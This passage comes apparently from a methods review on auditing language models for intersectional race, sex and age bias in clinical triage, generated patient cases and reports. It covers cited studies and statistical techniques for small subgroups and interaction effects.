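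*EQUITRIAGE* is less useful for studying race because it kept each patient's race the same, replacing each name with one from the same racial group. Its results by race therefore show whether the effect of sex differs between racial groups, but not whether a model treats Black and White patients differently.

The clearest intersectional result is for sex and age. These are again ratios of changes against women to changes against men:

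| Model | Ages 18–44 | Ages 45–64 | 65 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 1.66 | 2.13 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.87 | 2.90 | 1.97 | 2.15 |

An audit of GPT-4.1 Nano by sex alone would find almost nothing, since the confidence interval for its overall ratio runs from 0.98 to 1.27. But changes went against men more often among younger patients and against women more often among older ones, and the two effects largely cancelled. Young and Matthews give no confidence intervals by age, but if the three age bands are similar in size, the difference between the youngest and oldest patients is too large to be sampling error, both for this model and for Gemini. Mistral and Nemotron showed no clear trend with age.

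The researchers point out that this trend differs from the best-known human pattern. Among patients hospitalized with a heart attack, the excess death rate for women compared with men is greatest at younger ages. An auditor who looked only for that pattern would have focused on the wrong age group.

The differences by race are much less certain. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.79 for Hispanic patients, 2.47 for Asian patients, 2.14 for White patients and 1.92 for Black patients. If the pairs had the same racial mix as the hospital's emergency visits, about 730 came from Hispanic patients, and the 95% confidence interval for their ratio would run from roughly 1.8 to 4.3. That range includes every other group's ratio. DeepSeek gave women less urgent levels in every racial group, but Hispanic women did not clearly fare worst.

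The patient's complaint mattered more than race. For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman's version less urgent in 91 pairs and the man's version less urgent in 10. An overall average would hide the size of this gap for a symptom where delay can be fatal.

### Medical advice and combined labels

Kondrup and Imouza tested advice to patients, which is closer to the text this kind of audit is meant to assess. They combined four age groups, three sexes and seven ethnic groups into 84 profiles and had Llama 3 8B answer 500 medical questions for each, which produced the 42,000 messages. Each profile had its own set of questions, so the test did not change identity alone. The model that wrote the questions was not given the profiles, so the sets should be similar on average, but differences between questions add noise.

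The messages had average Flesch reading ease scores of 5.9 for men, 4.8 for women and −3.5 for intersex patients, where a higher score means easier text. Intersex patients who were Indigenous or Black got some of the hardest text.

When Kondrup and Imouza crossed sex with ethnicity, the largest gaps doubled. They call this a strong amplification, but simple addition could explain all of it. The gap by sex alone is 5.9 − (−3.5) = 9.4 points. If the gap between the ethnic groups with the easiest and hardest texts were also about 9.4, the two would add up to 18.8, twice the gap for ethnicity. To show amplification, Kondrup and Imouza would have to find gaps clearly larger than the sum. The result is still relevant to an Indigenous intersex patient who gets the harder text, provided that the scores reflect real difficulty and not just formatting.

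*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), reports a much larger test. According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected over 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups.

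The intersectional groups in the study included Black unhoused patients, Black transgender women and Black transgender men. Kondrup and Imouza report that models were more likely to classify all three groups as urgent and to recommend inpatient care and mental health assessments for them. The additional care may not help these patients, since an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can delay treatment for the problem that brought them to hospital.

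These results show that patients with combined labels got different recommendations, but they don't establish an interaction between the labels. The high rate of mental health assessments for Black transgender women might come almost entirely from the word "transgender". To find out, an auditor would compare four versions of each case: one with both labels, two with one label each, and one with neither.

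### A large audit that found almost no difference

Pain treatment is a natural place to look for bias because doctors in the United States have often undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients. Q-Pain, a set of clinician-written cases, was published in 2021 along with a test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that found significant differences in treatment between groups defined by race and gender. Both models predate the training that now makes chatbots follow instructions and avoid offensive answers.

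In their pain audit, Young and Matthews tested much newer models on 50 Q-Pain cases and six cases of their own. They presented each case with eight patient identities, which combined four racial groups with two sexes, and conveyed each identity with either a label or a name. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each pairing a model with a particular reasoning setting. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided about pain relief. In the Q-Pain cases, they decided whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high.

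The researchers made 1,386 comparisons between White men and each of the other seven groups. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons across the study. This null result is stronger than most because they also tested for equivalence, checking whether each whole confidence interval fell within a set limit. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point. One point is a generous limit, but on the Q-Pain cases 237 of 238 differences were also within a quarter of a point.

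On the Q-Pain cases, no group's average rating differed from White men's by more than 0.17 points. An interaction combines three such differences, so in these averages it could be at most about 0.5 points.

The opioid results are less precise. On the Q-Pain cases, 229 of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were within five. For the six other cases, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 points. Nine of the 17 configurations run on Q-Pain offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so no group could be offered one much more often. The expert's answer in all 50 cases was to offer the low dose, so the audit cannot show whether models give opioids to some groups when they should refuse.

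Six differences remained significant when the researchers corrected only within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients over White men. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered an opioid to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. These may be real effects in particular models, but they don't support the idea that models undertreat Black women's pain.

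The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. Llama 3.2 recommended the high dose for White men in 93% of its answers, and Gemma 3 12B did so in 6%. When the researchers ran the same Gemma model through a different service and at a different numerical precision, its high-dose rate rose by about 25 percentage points. A hospital therefore has to test the exact setup it plans to use.

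Saravi and colleagues' study is a useful comparison because it was designed from the start to test for an interaction between race and sex. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 705 dental X-rays with ten combinations of race and sex. Some recommendations changed significantly with race or sex, but by less than 6% of one step on the rating scales, and no interaction was significant. However, the three models' diagnoses agreed little more than would be expected by chance, so at least some of the models were probably reading the X-rays badly, which weakens the null result.

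### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing statistical significance instead of effect size. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek gave the woman's version a less urgent level in about 8.2% of pairs and the man's version in 3.8%. This net difference of 4.4 percentage points was easy to detect with 9,346 pairs. The pain audit, with 50 Q-Pain cases, could not have ruled out a difference of that size in many of its opioid comparisons. So the two audits may be compatible, even though only one reports bias.

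The amount of bias a test finds also depends on the task. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found stereotyped associations in all ten models they tested. One of their prompts told the model to invent a White patient and a Black patient and then choose which was more likely to be "adherent" and which "resistant". A model with only a slight preference can make the same choice every time, so a forced choice can produce a high bias score. A stereotype has much less opportunity to affect a pain rating for a single patient with a broken leg. In the first part of the pain audit, the clinical case explained at least 86% of the variation in ratings.

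The choice of cue can also change the conclusion. In an experiment with 14.8 million prompts, cited by Young and Matthews, Tonneau and colleagues found that the size and even the direction of a bias depended on which cue stood for a group. In the pain audit, the small advantage for Black patients was weaker with names than with labels.

Newer models may be less biased, as the contrast between GPT-3 and the pain audit suggests. But model generation cannot explain all of the disagreement between studies, because *EQUITRIAGE* found a clear difference by sex for Gemini 3 Flash, whereas the pain audit found no significant difference for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Noise probably explains some of the remaining disagreement, particularly in Lee and colleagues' study, where the largest gaps seem to be based on a few dozen patients and one answer for each version.

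### From triage levels to clinical text

A triage level is only indirect evidence about the quality of generated clinical text. A model could give two patients the same level and still describe one as "anxious" and leave out a symptom for the other. It could also write equally complete notes for both but choose different levels. The pain audit's models wrote a one-sentence explanation with each answer, but the researchers did not analyse these explanations.

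*Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (2024) is more direct evidence, though it tested a model that is now very old. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write medical reports on 200 patients under different racial identities. They found bias in how 16 reports restated the patient's information and significant disparities in the diagnoses of 21. In one example, the model invented a safari trip to South Africa for Black male patients. A made-up travel history could lead a doctor to look for the wrong infection, and a test that recorded only a triage level might miss the fabrication.

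An auditor should therefore swap identities in the task the hospital will use the model for. For an ambient scribe, the auditor would keep the visit transcript the same, change the patient's name and record, and check each note for missing symptoms, invented facts and stigmatizing words. Generating several notes with the same transcript, name and record would show how much notes vary by chance. This test would still miss speech recognition errors caused by the patient's voice or accent, because it starts from the transcript.

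## Checking which patients a model invents for a diagnosis

In an identity-swap test, the auditor specifies the patient's race, sex and age. When a model invents a teaching case, it generates those details itself, so the auditor has to count them over many cases.

### How the audit works

The auditor asks for a typical patient with a named disease, many times and in several wordings, without mentioning identity. Each request starts a new conversation, so that earlier cases cannot influence later ones. The auditor then extracts the race, sex and age from every case and compares each combination with real patients:

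misrepresentation = group's share of invented patients − group's share of real patients

The combinations matter because opposite gaps can cancel out here too. If the real patients are split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men, a model that invents only Black women and White men in equal numbers still has the right share of women and of Black patients.

A program can do most of the extraction. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026) searched each case for a race label, then for keywords, and left the rest for a person to check. French marks gender in many words, and *Women do not have heart attacks!* (Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues, 2025) used those markers to identify the patient's gender. Its program was right in 98% of the 350 cases one author checked by hand. Cases with no stated race or sex need their own row in the results, because counting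 them in the total lowers every group's share.

Checking whether a model underrepresents a small group requires many generated cases. If a group makes up 2% of real patients, a set of 50 cases from a model that matched the real proportions would still include nobody from that group 36% of the time. With 1,000 cases, that would almost never happen.

### GPT-4 and sarcoidosis

Travis Zack and colleagues introduced this design in a study of GPT-4 across 18 diseases, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2024. According to *Study Assesses GPT-4's Potential to Perpetuate Racial, Gender Biases* (Brigham and Women's Hospital, 2023), they wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times, for 1,000 cases per disease. GPT-4 exaggerated known demographic differences in 89% of the diseases. The model is now very old, but later audits have reused the method and the prevalence data.

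The best-known result concerns sarcoidosis. AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT perpetuates racial and gender biases* reports that of 1,000 invented patients, 966 were Black, 835 were female and 810 were Black women. Women therefore made up 84% of the Black patients (810 ÷ 966).

*Sarcoidosis in America Analysis Based on Health Care Use* (Baughman, Field and colleagues, 2016) counted real sarcoidosis patients in an insurance database covering about 15% of US residents. The number of cases per 100,000 was 141.4 for Black adults, 49.8 for White adults, 21.7 for Hispanic adults and 18.9 for Asian adults. Black women had the highest rate, at 178.5, and women overall were twice as likely as men to have the disease.

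These are rates, so the auditor has to convert them into shares of patients. If US adults are about 62% White, 17% Hispanic, 12% Black and 6% Asian, the result is roughly this:

| | GPT-4's patients | Real patients (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 81.0% | 22% |
| Black men | 15.6% | 11% |
| Other women | 2.5% | 45% |
| Other men | 0.9% | 22% |

The share of Black women among GPT-4's invented patients was almost four times the real figure, mostly because it made too many patients Black. If a third of its patients had been Black and 84% of those patients had still been women, Black women would have been about 28% of the total, not far above the real figure.

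There is also almost no interaction between race and sex. If GPT-4 had picked them independently, 0.966 × 0.835 = 80.7% of the patients would have been Black women, and the actual figure was 81.0%. Exaggerating the share of Black patients and the share of women separately was enough to produce the exaggerated share of Black women.

Zack and colleagues also ran identity-swap tests. Brigham and Women's Hospital reports that in one of them, GPT-4 was more likely to rate Black men as abusing the opioid Percocet than women of any of four racial groups. Because this compares Black men only with women, sex alone could explain the difference.

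### When the real figures are poor

Estimates of sarcoidosis prevalence vary widely. *Sarcoidosis in black women in the United States* reports a prevalence of 2.0% among participants in a long-running health study, about 11 times the rate for Black women in the insurance data. The study relied on self-reported diagnoses, whereas the insurance figure counts only patients who saw a doctor for the disease in a given year.

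An error of that size doesn't affect the audit if it is the same for every group, because the shares depend only on how the groups' rates compare. In the studies collected in *Sarcoidosis Epidemiology* (Hena, 2020), the rate of new diagnoses in the United States was between 2.2 and 3.9 times as high for Black people as for White people. A ratio of four would make about 40% of patients Black. To reach GPT-4's 97%, the disease would have to be about 170 times as common in Black adults as in White adults. An auditor can use this kind of calculation to check whether a finding holds under every plausible baseline, as a misrepresentation of only five percentage points for sarcoidosis would not.

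The right baseline also depends on which patients the cases should resemble. *Epidemiology of Sarcoidosis in U.S. Veterans from 2003 to 2019* reported that 52.2% of US veterans newly diagnosed with sarcoidosis were Black and 13.5% were women, so Black women made up at most 13.5% of those patients. But HCPLive (2023) reported that 61.6% of people hospitalized with the disease were women.

Even accurate counts of diagnoses can be a bad target for the mix of patients a model generates. Ducel and colleagues point out that doctors miss heart attacks in women and depression in men, so a model that reproduced the recorded figures would repeat those mistakes. Equal numbers of men and women would also be a bad target for a disease such as prostate cancer. It is sensible to choose the target according to how the text will be used. Synthetic records that stand in for a hospital's patients should match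 that hospital's population, but teaching cases can deliberately include more of the patients whom doctors tend to overlook.

### Two reasoning models

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the GPT-4 audit with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that work through a problem in writing before they answer. They used the same 18 diseases and wrote ten prompts for each, all specifying a US population. They ran each prompt 100 times on each model, producing 36,000 cases. Fewer than 0.1% of the case pairs they compared were near-duplicates.

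For each disease, they subtracted each group's share of real patients from its share of the invented patients. They counted a difference of more than 20 percentage points as significant misrepresentation, and thresholds of 10 and 30 points led to the same conclusions. The first five rows below are medians across the 18 diseases, in percentage points. The paper reports a GPT-4 median only for Black patients.

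| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +15 | +44 | +31 |
| White patients | | −8 | −21 |
| Hispanic patients | | −14 | −9 |
| Asian patients | | −5 | −4 |
| Women | | −27 | −23 |
| Diseases more than 20 points off on race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Diseases more than 20 points off on gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The newer models were clearly no better than GPT-4 on race and about the same on gender. The comparison uses GPT-4's published results instead of a new run, but naming the country should, if anything, have helped the newer models.

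Results for individual diseases varied widely around the medians, with DeepSeek-R1's misrepresentation of Black patients ranging from −21 to +81 points. Both models exaggerated whichever gender was more common among real patients, so the median for women is probably negative because the list had more male-majority diseases, not because the models generally leave women out.

Docking and colleagues report race and gender separately, with no figures for combinations such as Black women. The separate figures still limit what the combined share can be. If a share *a* of the patients are Black and a share *b* are women, the share who are Black women is at least *a* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. For GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients, this gives a narrow range of 80.1% to 83.5%. If half the patients were Black and half were women, the range would be 0% to 50%. The researchers could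 calculate the combined shares without new requests to the models, since they already extracted both attributes from the cases.

Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 randomly chosen cases. The model justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", but did not cite figures. They suggest that models may describe a prototypical patient instead of sampling from the people who have the disease, and that reasoning may strengthen the stereotype by bringing it up. This is plausible, but 20 cases from one model cannot establish it, and they did not test the same models with reasoning off.

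When a model describes a Black woman for every sarcoidosis case, its prototype comes from the group at highest risk rather than the group with the most patients. The disease is nearly three times as common in Black adults as in White adults, but there are about five times as many White adults, so by the estimate above about 59% of patients are White. A model that always described the most common patient would describe a White woman.

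### Model size and the missing women

Larger models may exaggerate more. In a test published in 2025, seven open models with between 1.8 and 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) wrote 140,000 synthetic health records covering 20 diseases. In one family of models, men made up 47% of the smallest model's hypertension patients and 97% of the largest model's, compared with 52% of real patients. The larger models also generally wrote fuller records. Of the 34-billion-parameter model's records, 97% were complete, compared with 63% of the smallest model's.

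Both findings need qualifying. A record counted as complete if it gave the patient's sex and race, so the completeness score does not measure clinical detail. Records that omit sex or race also distort the bias figures. Women made up 77% of the smallest model's lupus records, 12 points below the real share of 89%, but 15% of those records gave no sex. Among the records that did, 91% were of women. The trend towards more sex bias in larger models was not statistically significant, and racial bias did not consistently increase with model size. Black patients made up 88% of the sarcoidosis records from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 54% of those from the 13-billion version. These results, too, cover sex and race separately.

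To study gender in more depth, Ducel and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on 2,048 real French cases, 51% of them about men, and generated 21,000 new cases covering ten conditions. When the prompt gave no gender, 64% of the patients were men and 34% were women. For heart attacks, the models invented 8.1 men for every woman, whereas the real ratio is about 1.5 to 1. They also invented more men than women with depression and osteoporosis, which are about twice as common in women. The exact ratios could change with other symptoms, because the symptoms in the prompts came from real cases and might themselves suggest a man or a woman.

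English-language results are similar. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that GPT-4 invented too many men for 14 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions, by 30 percentage points on average. The later GPT-4o invented too many men for 73% of the conditions, by 19 points, and too many women for the rest. In China, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that three models invented too many patients who were male, Han, highly educated or on high incomes. An audit there therefore needs to check different attributes from one in the United States.

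### Stating the patient's identity in the prompt

Ducel and colleagues recommend stating demographic information in the prompt. Whoever builds the set can then draw each patient's race, sex and age at random from the target population and put them in the prompt.

Asking the model itself to choose patients' demographics at random works badly. Xing and Gouliev told five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to follow the real racial distribution and avoid stereotypes. The racial distribution of the invented patients still differed significantly from the real one for all five models and all ten diseases. One likely reason is that a model writing one case at a time has no record of the patients it has already produced.

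Models do not always follow an identity stated in the prompt. About 12% of the French cases did not match the requested gender, rising to 24% for breast cancer, where the models mostly wrote women when asked for men. Someone therefore has to check the finished cases. Models may be even less reliable when the prompt combines several attributes. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found that models answering surveys as people with several stated attributes adopt only one or two of them. That test did not involve clinical text, but it is a good reason to check every attribute in an invented case.

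A model can also follow the stated identity but get the illness wrong. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four models fill in a depression questionnaire as patients with 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The models overstated depression in every group with national survey data for comparison, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a scale of 0 to 24. They also failed to reproduce a racial gap. Real Black adults score 0.33 points above White adults on average, but simulated Black patients scored 0.13 points below simulated White patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

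The combined effects of the attributes differed from the sum of their separate effects, but the attributes did not reinforce each other. Among high-income patients, transgender women scored 0.39 points below that sum and cisgender men scored 0.46 points above it. The pattern reversed among middle-income patients. These interactions are small compared with the general inflation. No national survey provides a benchmark for judging which scores for transgender patients are realistic.

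### Harm to students and to later models

In GPT-4's sarcoidosis cases, nine in every 1,000 patients are men who are not Black, although such men make up more than a fifth of real patients. Zack and colleagues warn that this imbalance could lead to overestimating the risk for Black women and underestimating it for everyone else. Removing Black women from the cases would also be a mistake, since Hena cites a death rate from sarcoidosis 12 times as high for Black Americans as for White Americans. Nobody yet knows how much invented cases change real diagnoses, and Docking and colleagues call for research on this.

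Synthetic records can pass the same distortions to models trained on them. Developers use these records because they can share them without exposing real patients. *MedEqualizer* (2025) describes earlier work in which synthetic data contained too few young Black women with obesity, which biased predictions of diabetes risk. Those data were tables, but underrepresenting a group causes the same problem in text.

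Keough's simulated patients show how caricature could do harm even when every group is included. About 0.6% of US adults score 20 or more on the questionnaire, which indicates severe depression. None of the 14,400 simulated cisgender patients scored that high, but 16 transgender patients did. A screening program trained on these records could learn to treat being transgender as a sign of severe depression, and it would have no example of a severely depressed cisgender patient of any race or income.

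## Small groups and many comparisons

Auditors can generate as many invented cases as they need, but a hospital has a limited number of real patients. Combining attributes splits those patients into smaller groups and increases the number of comparisons between them. Both changes make large gaps more likely to appear by chance.

### How fast groups shrink

Herlihy and colleagues drew 5,000 patients from the records of people with diabetes admitted to 130 US hospitals. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Crossing two sexes, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gave 32 groups. Eight had fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

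The sampling error of a group's average depends on the size of the group:

standard error = s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation of individual scores and n is the number of patients. The 95% margin of error is about two standard errors on either side of the average. If the quality scores for these patients' reports had a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin would be 0.015 for all women, 0.03 for women over 80 and 0.32 for the six Hispanic women over 80. An average of 0.60 for those six would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.28 to 0.92.

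Some measures use only part of a group. Recall for pneumothorax counts only patients who have one, so it can't be calculated for a group of six if none of them does.

The usual formulas can also make estimates for tiny groups look far more certain than they are. If all six reports in a group state the main finding correctly, both the textbook interval for a percentage and an ordinary bootstrap run from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a better formula for small samples, runs from 61% to 100%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes free auditing software for medical imaging that uses the Wilson interval. For average scores, Herlihy and colleagues estimate one standard deviation from all the groups together. When they estimated it separately for each group, the intervals missed the true value much more often than they should have. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025)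 offers a Bayesian method for groups too small for the usual large-sample tests.

### Gaps that come from chance alone

Suppose a model writes 1,200 reports and serves everyone equally well, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The auditor divides the patients into equal groups and subtracts the worst average from the best:

| Groups | Reports in each | Expected gap | Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
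|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 0.018 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 150 | 0.093 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

When there is no true gap between groups, dividing the same reports into eight groups instead of two makes the expected gap between the highest and lowest averages about five times as large. The standard error of each average doubles because each group has a quarter as many reports. The highest and lowest of eight averages are also usually about 2.5 times as far apart, in standard errors, as two averages are.

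An auditor can estimate the gap expected by chance in real data by shuffling the patients' attributes. A computer reassigns them at random, keeping every group the same size, and records the largest gap. After a few thousand repeats, the auditor can see how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the one in the audit.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the difference and the ratio between best and worst. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into between 5 and 150 groups. Every measure overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem less fair across 40 language groups than across 15 age groups, even if its true performance varied equally across both.

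Researchers still use these measures on generated text. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), an audit of explanations that language models wrote for science students in India and the United States, reports both an average deviation and a best-minus-worst gap. It interprets a small average deviation with a large gap as a sign that a few profiles, typically the most marginalised, suffer most of the harm. But chance also produces this pattern, as in the example with eight groups and no true differences, where the average deviation would be about 0.024 and the gap 0.093.

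*Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) uses disparate impact, the ratio between two groups' rates of a favourable result, where 1 means equality. For one model, the ratio fell from about 0.83 for single attributes to below 0.72 for combinations of five. The paper attributes the fall to intersectional bias. That may be right, but smaller groups would lower the ratio even without bias, so the fall needs to be compared with results from shuffled data.

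### Subtracting the sampling error

Lum and colleagues show that the variance between group averages, a measure of how widely they spread, has two parts:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

A group's sampling variance is the square of its standard error. To estimate the true variance, the auditor subtracts the average sampling variance from the observed variance and reports zero if the result is negative.

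For eight groups of 150 reports each, the sampling variance of each group's average is 0.4² ÷ 150 = 0.00107. If the eight averages have a variance of 0.0016, the corrected variance is 0.0016 − 0.00107 = 0.00053. The standard deviation between groups therefore falls from 0.040 to 0.023.

An ordinary bootstrap needs a second correction. The observed averages already contain sampling error, and resampling the data adds about the same amount again. In the example, the variance in the bootstrap samples would average about 0.0016 + 0.00107 = 0.00267. Subtracting the sampling variance once returns the uncorrected 0.0016, so getting the correct 0.00053 requires subtracting it twice. For percentages, Lum and colleagues give an exact formula that subtracts slightly less than twice the sampling variance.

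The simulation used 5,000 people in 100 groups. When all the groups had the same true accuracy, the true variance between groups was zero. The 95% bootstrap intervals contained zero in none of 1,000 runs with either no correction or one, and in more than 99% of runs with two. When true accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% across equal-sized groups, the intervals contained the true variance in 15% of runs with no correction, 68% with one and 95% with two.

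The correction can also change a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records to predict who earned over $50,000, then compared the share of high earners it correctly identified in each group. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age, but the intervals included zero after the double correction.

A corrected variance measures how much the groups differ overall, but identifying the group with the worst reports requires an estimate for each group.

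### Learning about a small group from related groups

Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression estimates a group's score partly from other groups that share its attributes. If women's reports and older patients' reports both score low, a low average for six older women is easier to believe. The model has this form:

group's score = baseline + effects of its sex, age band and race + an adjustment for that exact combination

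For the diabetes patients, this means 10 terms for single attributes and 32 for the combinations. With that many terms, the model could reproduce every raw average, including the noise. To prevent this, the researchers use lasso regression, which picks the terms that minimise

Σ (modelled score − raw average)² ÷ (standard error)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the terms, ignoring sign)

The sum before the plus sign measures how badly the model fits, with more weight on large groups because their standard errors are smaller. The rest is a penalty for complexity, so an adjustment stays in the model only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. The result is the raw averages if λ is zero, and the same score for every group if λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model on most of the data and checking its predictions on the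 rest.

On the diabetes data, structured regression estimated the true values much more accurately than raw averages did, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older and simpler methods, the James–Stein estimator and empirical Bayes, did about as well. Both pull each group's average towards the overall average. Structured regression's main advantages are that it provides confidence intervals and can include other explanations for a gap. For example, an auditor of X-ray reports could add each group's average number of positive findings to allow for case mix.

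Regression can also be used to test whether an interaction is needed. The auditor fits one model with only the separate effects of the attributes and another that adds their interactions, then uses an F-test to check whether the second fits better than chance would explain. Herlihy and colleagues applied this to 4,282 audio clips transcribed by five speech recognition systems. Treating every clip as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001). But the clips came from only 105 speakers. When they first averaged the results for each speaker, the separate effects of race and gender explained the differences, and there was no longer good evidence of an interaction. An audit of clinical text could make the same mistake if it treated multiple reports about the same patient as independent.

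Health researchers often use a related method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, or MAIHDA. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, explain it in two steps. The first model estimates how much scores vary between intersectional groups and how much they vary between patients in the same group. It then combines each group's raw average with the overall mean:

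estimate = R × group's average + (1 − R) × overall mean

R = between-group variance ÷ (between-group variance + within-group variance ÷ n)

R is the reliability of a group's raw average. If the standard deviation is 0.05 between groups and 0.4 within them, R is 0.91 for a group of 620, 0.70 for a group of 150 and 0.09 for a group of six. Suppose the six patients' reports average 0.50 and the overall mean is 0.75. The estimate for the six is then 0.09 × 0.50 + 0.91 × 0.75 = 0.73, so an alarming gap of 0.25 from the overall mean shrinks to about 0.02.

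The second model adds the separate effects of the attributes. Each group's remaining deviation is its interaction effect. Estimates for small groups now move towards what the separate effects predict instead of towards the overall mean, which is why Evans and colleagues prefer them. The proportional drop in between-group variance from the first model to the second is the share that additive effects explain.

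In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, for example, intersectional groups accounted for 23.2% of the variation in whether people had a primary care provider. Age alone explained 48.4% of the variation between groups, and immigration status explained 17.8%. Race and gender explained about 5% each, so an analysis of those two alone would have missed most of the inequality.

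Additive effects usually explain most of the variation between groups. In *The relationship and heterogeneity of family participation and social participation*, a study of older adults, additive effects explained 85% of the differences between groups in social participation. The median in earlier health research was 93%. These figures describe people's health and lives, so the proportion could differ for generated text, but they are a reason to expect small interactions.

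Differences between groups can matter even when they account for a small share of the total variation. Evans and colleagues describe a study of birthweight in which intersectional groups explained only 2.9% of the variation among single births, yet the highest and lowest predicted group averages were 388 grams apart. Generated reports could show the same pattern. In the example above, groups would explain only 1.5% of the variation, but the best and worst of eight groups would typically differ by 0.14 in true quality. An auditor should publish the groups' estimated scores as well as the percentage of variation they explain.

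This percentage does not automatically grow as the auditor adds groups, unlike the best-minus-worst gap. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, tested increasingly complex groupings on a survey of more than 42,000 people and found no significant relation between the number of groups and the share of variation between them.

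MAIHDA is most useful when there are dozens of groups. With only two sexes and two racial groups, the auditor can calculate the single interaction directly. Structured regression is better for measures such as precision, which are calculated for a group rather than for each patient.

Neither method can make up for the lack of data in a group of six patients. Evans and colleagues warn that shrinking estimates protects against false alarms but can hide true interactions in small groups. They also advise checking whether the smallest groups all come from one minority, because the model will then shrink those patients' estimates the most. An auditor should report the raw average next to the adjusted one.

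### How much data an interaction needs

For N reports in four equal groups, the standard errors are:

difference between women and men = 2s ÷ √N

interaction between sex and race = 4s ÷ √N

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a single-attribute difference, because the interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the reports, whereas the difference combines two, each from half. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many reports as detecting a single-attribute difference of the same size. With 1,200 reports and a standard deviation of 0.4, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.065 between women and men, but an interaction would have to be 0.13 to have the same chance of being detected.

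The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) starts from the same doubling of the standard error, which quadruples the required sample. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the single-attribute effect, which quadruples the sample again, to 16 times the original.

Regression output can obscure this because, as *most multifactor interventions have interactions* (2020) explains, the relative standard errors depend on how the analyst codes the attributes. If the analyst codes each attribute as −1 or +1, all the standard errors are the same, but the interaction coefficient is only a quarter of the interaction as defined here. An auditor can avoid confusion by calculating the interaction from the four averages.

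The assumption that the interaction is half as large does not always hold. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out that the likely size of an interaction depends on its shape, and distinguishes effects that reverse, disappear or merely weaken. Suppose women's reports score 0.04 below men's among White patients, with four equal groups and a standard deviation of 0.4:

| Gap among Black patients | Interaction | Reports needed for 80% power |
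|---|---|---|
| Reversed (women 0.04 ahead) | 0.08 | 3,100 |
| None | 0.04 | 12,500 |
| Half as large (women 0.02 behind) | 0.02 | 50,000 |

A reversal is the pattern a single-attribute audit is most likely to miss, but the easiest to detect in an intersectional audit. Even so, detecting one takes more than twice as many reports as the 1,341 in Chen and colleagues' test set, and few audits could detect a gap that weakens without reversing.

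Unequal group sizes further reduce precision. The MIMIC-CXR test set described earlier had 6,585 records from Black and White patients, but only 576 were from Black men. For estimating this interaction, the full set is about as informative as 4,400 records split equally among the groups. Adding 500 Black men would improve the estimate far more than adding 500 White men. Sutariya and Petersen built a more balanced test set from the same collection by sampling 35 positive X-rays for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, where that many existed. Balanced sampling changes the overall average, so the auditor has to reweight the results before applying them to the hospital's patients as a whole.

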